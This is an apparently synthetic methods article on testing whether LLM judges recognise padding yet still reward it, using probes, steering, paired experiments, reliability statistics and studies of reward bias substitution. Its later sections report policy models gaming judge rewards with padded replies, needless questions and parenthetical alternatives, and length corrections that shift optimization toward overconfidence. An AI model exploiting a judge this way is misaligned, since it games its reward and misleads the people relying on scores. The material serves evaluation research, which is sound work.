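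This failure differs from the one with length. The user's opinion may stop the model from working out the answer, or the model may work it out and then lose it before the last step. In either case, changing the weights of the last step can't recover it. The information might also survive in earlier layers, or in a form that a linear classifier misses, so probing every layer would be a useful next step.

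### From a probe to knowledge

A probe can succeed even if the judge's activations don't encode the value, because the probe is trained on human labels and may get the value from those labels. For example, the activations could reflect that two sentences of the padded exercise answer mean the same thing without containing anything to suggest that this is a fault. If people then label hundreds of such answers as worse, the probe learns to link repetition with low quality, and its success looks like evidence that the judge encodes that value.

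Even a 41-parameter probe, usually defended as too small to learn much, can reverse a signal. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the untrained logit lens gave the wrong answer at every depth on adversarial pairs. If a layer favours the worse answer in 75% of pairs, a probe that gives that layer a negative weight is right in 75% of them. That accuracy is real, but the probe achieves it by learning from the labels to reverse the judge's consistent preference for the wrong answer.

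A better reply is to test the probe on different material, because a general sense of quality should carry over to new questions. The results are mostly discouraging. The LLMBar probe lost 29 points of accuracy when applied to RewardBench 2, and when Mukherjee and Sitaram held out each of eight benchmarks in turn, the probe beat the judges' verdicts on only one. Pooling the training data from several benchmarks produced a gain of 3 points on the one left out. Probes carry over between judges to some extent. One trained on 49 judges improved on the verdicts of the fiftieth by about 8 points on LLMBar, but the labels still came from LLMBar.

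To detect padding, an experimenter could train the probe on simple pairs of texts about cookery or travel, where one text in each pair obviously repeats itself. The experimenter would then freeze the probe and apply it to the judge's activations as the judge scores the exercise answers. Success would show that the activations represent padding in a general way, but not that the judge counts padding as a fault, which needs a separate test.

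Unmeasured surface features are harder to rule out, because the nine that Mukherjee and Sitaram removed don't include tone, vocabulary or the habits of a particular writer. If different people or models wrote the better and worse answers in a benchmark, a probe could score well by recognizing the author. Reward models do respond to such habits. Fein and colleagues measured how much more likely each answer was under one language model than under others, and found correlations of up to 0.37 between this measure and the rewards. Researchers can remove any feature they think of, and it is mildly reassuring that removing eight features as well as length, rather than length alone, made almost no difference in the four benchmarks where Mukherjee and Sitaram checked. It is also hard to explain the length-balanced result by features that matter only because they correlate with length.

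If a probe finds padding in the judge's activations, it's unlikely that the information was missing. But the probe still can't show whether the judge failed to detect the padding or detected it and failed to apply the relevant value, because in either case the information can be present without affecting the score. Activations contain a lot of information that never affects the output, probably including the number of commas in an answer, and its presence doesn't mean that the judge noticed it.

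Steering could narrow this down. The experimenter would first ask the judge whether various answers are padded, and find a direction in its activations that controls its reply, so that adding the direction makes the judge say yes and ablating it makes the judge say no. This would show that the judge can act on the information in that form. The experimenter would then measure activation along the same direction while the judge scores the padded exercise answer with an ordinary prompt. If the reading is as high as it is when the judge correctly reports padding, and the score is still a 9, the judge has registered the padding in a usable form and failed to mark it down, unless its standard tolerates padding. A low reading would suggest that the judge checks for padding only when asked.

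## Running several tests on the same answers

Finding padding in a judge's activations for one answer doesn't explain why the judge overrated a different answer. The same problem affects tests that use questions or critiques. Suppose a judge correctly names the padded answer in 70% of pairs and gives the padded answer the higher score in 30%. These averages don't show that the judge recognizes padding and ignores it, because the pairs it scored wrongly may be the same pairs where it couldn't tell which answer was padded and so had no knowledge to apply.

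If the judge names K% of pairs correctly and scores E% wrongly, the share of pairs in both groups is at least K + E − 100 and at most the smaller of K and E. Here it could be anything from 0 to 30%. The two percentages guarantee an overlap only when they add up to more than 100, and even then the experimenter can't tell from them which pairs are in it.

Mancoridis and colleagues had a model write an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then asked the same model in a separate query whether the text was a slant rhyme. The rate at which models contradicted themselves ranged from about 1.5% of examples for o3-mini to about 32% for GPT-4o. The paper reports these rates as 0.03 and 0.64 because it doubles them, so that guessing scores 1.

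### A combined experiment

For a judge, the experimenter could take 200 health questions and prepare three answers to each: a concise one, a padded one with the same facts, and an informative one as long as the padded one. The judge then does five tasks, each in a fresh conversation:

1. **Ordinary scoring.** It scores the concise and padded answers under the usual rubric.
2. **Rerun.** It scores them again, to measure the noise floor.
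3. **Question about the case.** It says which of the two answers repeats itself.
4. **Critique.** It lists the faults in a single answer or writes "none". The concise and informative answers are clean controls for false alarms.
5. **Question about the standard.** It says whether repetition like this should count against an answer under the rubric.

Fresh conversations keep one reply from influencing the next, but the questions and critiques still can't show what the judge noticed while scoring. If the judge writes a rationale before its score, the experimenter should keep the rationale as evidence.

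The experimenter should also ask the question about the case for the padded and informative answers, where picking the longer one is no help.

### A worked example

Suppose the two main tests give these results:

| | Padded answer scores higher | Concise answer scores higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge names the padded answer correctly | 70 | 110 | 180 |
| Judge names the wrong answer | 14 | 6 | 20 |

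*Invented results for 200 pairs.*

Some of the 180 correct replies will be lucky guesses. If the judge knows the answer in k pairs and guesses in the rest with a 50% chance of being right, then

k + (200 − k)/2 = 180

so k is 160. The judge guessed in the other 40 pairs and was right in about 20 of them.

The judge scored the padded answer higher in 70 of the 180 pairs where it had correctly named the padded answer. Even if all 20 lucky guesses are among those 70, the judge still preferred the padded answer in about 50 (31%) of the 160 pairs where it could recognize the padding. If it also noticed the padding while scoring those 50 or so, it either failed to apply the value or used a different standard.

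The 31% is a cautious estimate. When the judge guessed wrongly, it scored the padded answer higher in 14 of 20 pairs. If it did so at the same rate on its lucky guesses, they account for only 14 of the 70 pairs, which leaves 56 known pairs, or 35%. The number of lucky guesses is also uncertain. With 20 wrong guesses, there could plausibly be 8 to 32 lucky ones, so the cautious estimate could be between 26% and 36%.

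The correction also assumes that the judge either knows the answer or guesses at random. If it picks the right answer 70% of the time when unsure, the same 180 correct replies imply about 133 known pairs and 47 lucky guesses. The cautious estimate then falls to 23 pairs, or 17%. Asking again with the answers swapped and the question reworded helps, because a judge guessing at random gets both questions right only a quarter of the time. But this is only a partial solution. When Mancoridis and colleagues simulated requiring a definition and several correct classifications before crediting a model with a concept, its success on further examples improved only modestly.

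The rerun then removes some of the noise. Suppose the padded answer wins again in 60 of the 70 pairs. In a fresh conversation, the judge says that the repetition should count against the answer in 48 of those pairs but not in the other 12, which suggests a different standard in those 12. Even if all 20 lucky guesses are among the 48, the judge's scores contradict both its recognition of the padding and its stated standard in the remaining 28, or about 18% of the known pairs.

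### Checking what the judge objects to

The question about the standard needs controls too, so the experimenter should also ask about repetition that helps the reader, such as a second reminder of a dangerous drug interaction or a one-line summary after a long explanation. A judge that would also deduct points for these may just be repeating common advice about writing.

It also helps to ask the judge how many points to deduct for repetition. A judge that would deduct half a point for repetition and add a full point for a friendlier tone can prefer the padded answer without being inconsistent.

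An AI judge can also name a fault and give a fairly high score while still following the rubric. The AI judges in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* noticed the missing section of the code but placed the essay in the tier for a correct final answer with acceptable reasoning, and their scores follow from that placement.

One of the exam answers that Mao and colleagues studied is harder to classify. A student solved a geometry problem but left out steps that the rubric required. Gemini's response acknowledged the missing algebra but treated it as implied by a mention of the law of cosines, and gave the answer 14 out of 14. The expert gave it 9. If Gemini answered in a fresh conversation that students should lose marks for unwritten steps under this rubric, its score would look like a failure to apply that standard. If it answered that they shouldn't, it would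 have a more lenient standard than the expert.

### What each pattern suggests

| Names the padded answer | Critique | Says padding should count | Ordinary scores | Favored explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About half the time | Reports padding as often in clean answers | Yes or no | Padded answer often higher | Missing concept |
| Usually | Seldom mentions the padding | Yes | Padded answer higher in both runs | Missed detection |
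| Usually | Reports padding, but seldom in clean answers | Yes | Padded answer higher in both runs | Failure to apply |
| Usually | Reports padding, but seldom in clean answers | No | Padded answer higher in both runs | Different standard |
| Usually | Reports padding, but seldom in clean answers | Yes | Winner changes between runs | Noise |
| About half the time | Seldom mentions the padding | Yes or no | Concise answer higher in both runs | Knowledge that the questions miss, or a preference for short answers |

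A judge can show different patterns for different kinds of padding. It might recognize copied sentences and mark them down, fail to recognize skilled paraphrase, and treat warm encouragement as a strength. The experimenter should apply the table to each kind separately.

Chance-level answers could also mean that the judge has the concept but the padding was too subtle for it to detect. To check, the experimenter can ask the same question about short texts with obvious repetition.

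The distinction between missed detection and failure to apply is the least certain. When a pair seems to show a failure to apply, the experimenter can add a neutral note about the repetition and check whether the judge still prefers the padded answer.

### When one test is harder than the other

A judge can seem to ignore what it knows because scoring is harder than answering a question about the case. The question names the feature and offers two answers, whereas in ordinary scoring the judge has to find the feature itself, weigh it against everything else and give a number.

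Signal detection theory can show the effect of the format alone. Let Φ be the reverse of z, so that it converts standard normal units back into a proportion. Under the theory's usual assumptions, a judge with sensitivity d′ and no bias is correct with probability

Φ(d′/√2) when it chooses between two answers

Φ(d′/2) when it classifies one answer at a time

A judge with a d′ of 1.8 will get 90% of the choices and 82% of the classifications right. If its mistakes in the two tasks are unrelated, it will pass the choice and fail the classification on about 32 of 200 pairs. Subtracting 20 lucky guesses leaves 12 apparent failures to apply the value, although the judge had equally good evidence in both tasks.

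Matching the format removes much of this problem. If the judge sees the answers side by side when scoring them, it should also see them side by side when answering the question, with the same room to reason. The experimenter can also ask for a concision score on the same scale as the overall score. If the judge gives the padded answer a lower concision score but a higher overall score than the other answer, its difficulty was evidently not with giving a number.

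As another control, the experimenter could insert false claims that are as hard to spot as padding, so that the judge identifies them in 90% of pairs too. Suppose the judge scores the answer with the false claim higher in only 5% of the pairs where it identified the claim, compared with 39% for padding (70 of 180). General difficulty with scoring would then not explain the padding result, and the experimenter could look for a cause specific to padding.

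Mancoridis and colleagues faced a similar objection, that using a concept might be harder than defining it. They replied with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. These examples support their claim about human understanding, but a task that people find easy can still be hard for a model.

The reverse pattern, in which a judge scores well but answers the direct question poorly, is informative because the difficulty of scoring can't explain it. Suppose a judge scores the concise answer higher in 180 of 200 pairs but correctly identifies the padded answer in only 120. The question may be badly worded, or the judge may be unable to report a distinction that its scores reflect. It may also prefer short answers. If it reliably scores the equally long informative answer above the padded one, its scores respond to more than length, and its replies to the question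 underestimate what it can distinguish. A probe could then check whether its activations encode the padding.

Even when a judge does well on the questions overall, the pairs with good scores and wrong replies are worth counting. The worked example had only 6, compared with 70 that had correct replies and bad scores. If it had had 60, the tests would mostly just disagree, about as often in one direction as the other, and it would be much less convincing to say that the judge knew the value in the 70 pairs but failed to apply it.

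### Why reliability depends on the answers

An experimenter might hope to summarize the judge with a standard reliability coefficient instead. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why this can be misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten elements, and Zhu calculated a coefficient called KR-20, which measures how consistently the elements separate better answers from worse ones:

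KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²)

K is the number of elements, pⱼ is the share of answers credited with element j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The formula does not depend on whether the verdicts are correct.

Suppose each of the ten elements appears in half of the answers, so the sum is 2.5. If all the answers are about equally good and their totals vary only by chance, s² is also about 2.5 and KR-20 is about zero. If the experimenter instead mixes strong and weak answers until s² reaches 5, KR-20 is about 0.56, even for a perfect judge.

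On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, although Claude got 4.72% of the elements wrong. In simulations with that error rate, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. KR-20 was 0.457 for a judge with a 20% error rate on a more varied set of answers, and 0.451 for one with a 10% error rate on a less varied set.

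The close match between 0.5223 and 0.5231 was partly a coincidence. Errors spread at random would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but Claude's errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised it again. Zhu tested only one judge, in a single run, and the 30 answers with unusable verdicts could contain more errors. But the argument about the formula doesn't depend on those results.

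The 31% in the worked example also depends on the chosen answers. Subtler padding would reduce the number of known pairs, and more appealing padding might increase the number of wrong scores. Two judges can therefore be compared only on the same pairs, and the experimenter should describe those pairs with the result. Zhu recommends reporting both kinds of error separately. Claude credited 10.4% of the missing elements and rejected only 0.1% of those present. These two rates describe its leniency far better than a coefficient of 0.52 does.

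The rerun in the combined experiment repeats the same prompt, so it measures only the randomness in the judge's output. Zhu therefore recommends rewording the instructions to find out how much the verdicts depend on phrasing.

### Answers selected for high scores

In the pairs so far, an experimenter decided what padding should look like. A model trained on the judge's scores will produce whatever the judge rewards, which may look quite different. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes models trained to continue conversations, with a small Qwen model as the judge. The models learned to write overlong replies, reaffirm earlier details, ask needless questions, and put several alternative replies in parentheses. Adding a reward based on length led to other exploits. All these exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers hadn't used for training.

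Few experimenters would have thought to test the parentheses. Conversely, training may never exploit some of the weaknesses that experimenters do test. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which published weaknesses a model exploits when trained against a particular judge.

Artificial answers can also make a judge look better than it is. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, Gemini matched the expert's score on 67.6% of machine-written answers but only 37.7% of answers by real students. The students' mistakes were less predictable to a language model, and rewriting their work in a different style didn't close the gap. A judge might likewise do well on padding written by a language model because that padding is more predictable.

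Keeping only high-scoring answers also changes which explanations matter. Suppose a judge marks down 80 of 100 padded answers, misses the padding in 10, and recognizes but rewards it in the other 10. If a developer keeps only the high-scoring answers, the 80 are removed. The judge does well on the full set, but it misjudged every padded answer that remains.

To test for this, the experimenter can have a model write 16 answers to each question, then keep the one with the highest score and a random one for comparison. Both answers then go through the same questions and critiques as the hand-made pairs. People, or a judge that took no part in the selection, decide which answers are padded. The experimenter can also cut the repetition from the selected answer and have the judge score both versions, although this, like any rewriting, can cause unintended changes.

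The judge should score the selected answers again before the experimenter compares anything. If 16 answers are equally good and noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score will be about 0.9 points too high on average. Scoring the answer again in a fresh conversation removes that excess. Without this step, noise would look like a preference for whatever the selected answers happened to contain.

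### Correcting one bias at a time

A developer who finds that a judge rewards padding will probably subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what happens when a model then trains on the corrected scores. They used a reward model from the Skywork series and a small Llama model. For each prompt, the Llama model wrote four answers, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was

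corrected reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens)/100

where tokens are words or word fragments and λ sets the size of the penalty.

| λ | Tokens per answer | Multiple-choice accuracy | Open-question accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 0.82 |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 0.84 |

*Averages over four training runs for each λ, from Lamparth and colleagues.*

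The length penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the model also became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither the drop in accuracy nor the rise in confidence, so the penalty is responsible. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias shifts optimization to a correlated feature. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models then score the lack of hedging as confidence.

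The increase in confidence is small, though, and the experiment doesn't show that the increase caused the loss of accuracy. The 95% interval for accuracy with the largest penalty is wide, from 29% to 52%. The clearest finding is that a correction can fix the feature it targets while the answers get worse.

A simplified model in the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose the original reward is the sum of length L, confidence C and true quality Q, and the correction removes L. If the features of the model's answers follow a normal distribution and β is the strength of the pull that keeps training close to the original model, the correction changes the trained model's averages by

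change in confidence = −Cov(L, C)/β

change in quality = −Cov(L, Q)/β

If the model's longer answers tend to be less confident, Cov(L, C) is negative and removing the reward for length raises confidence. If its longer answers also tend to be better, removing the reward lowers quality. These covariances describe the answers the model gives during training, which may differ from those in the test set.

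Lamparth and colleagues use this model to prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias, and an overcorrection can look identical on a fixed test set, even if the test includes the real quality of every answer. This is because the same corrected reward can improve one starting model and harm another.

They also rechecked a published length correction on five reward models. Across all the answers to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons all four of the leading reward models favored shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original response to length. The correction appeared to work in the pooled figure because that figure mixed differences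 between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt.

Minimal pairs are still the clearest way to find out whether padding affects a score, because they hold everything else fixed. For the same reason, they can't show what a model will do once padding no longer raises its score. After correcting a judge, a developer should use it to select or train on new answers, starting from at least two different models, then measure the answers' length, confidence, flattery and real quality. If none of the other features has shifted, Lamparth and colleagues would allow the developer to claim only that the models did not replace padding with another of the measured features.
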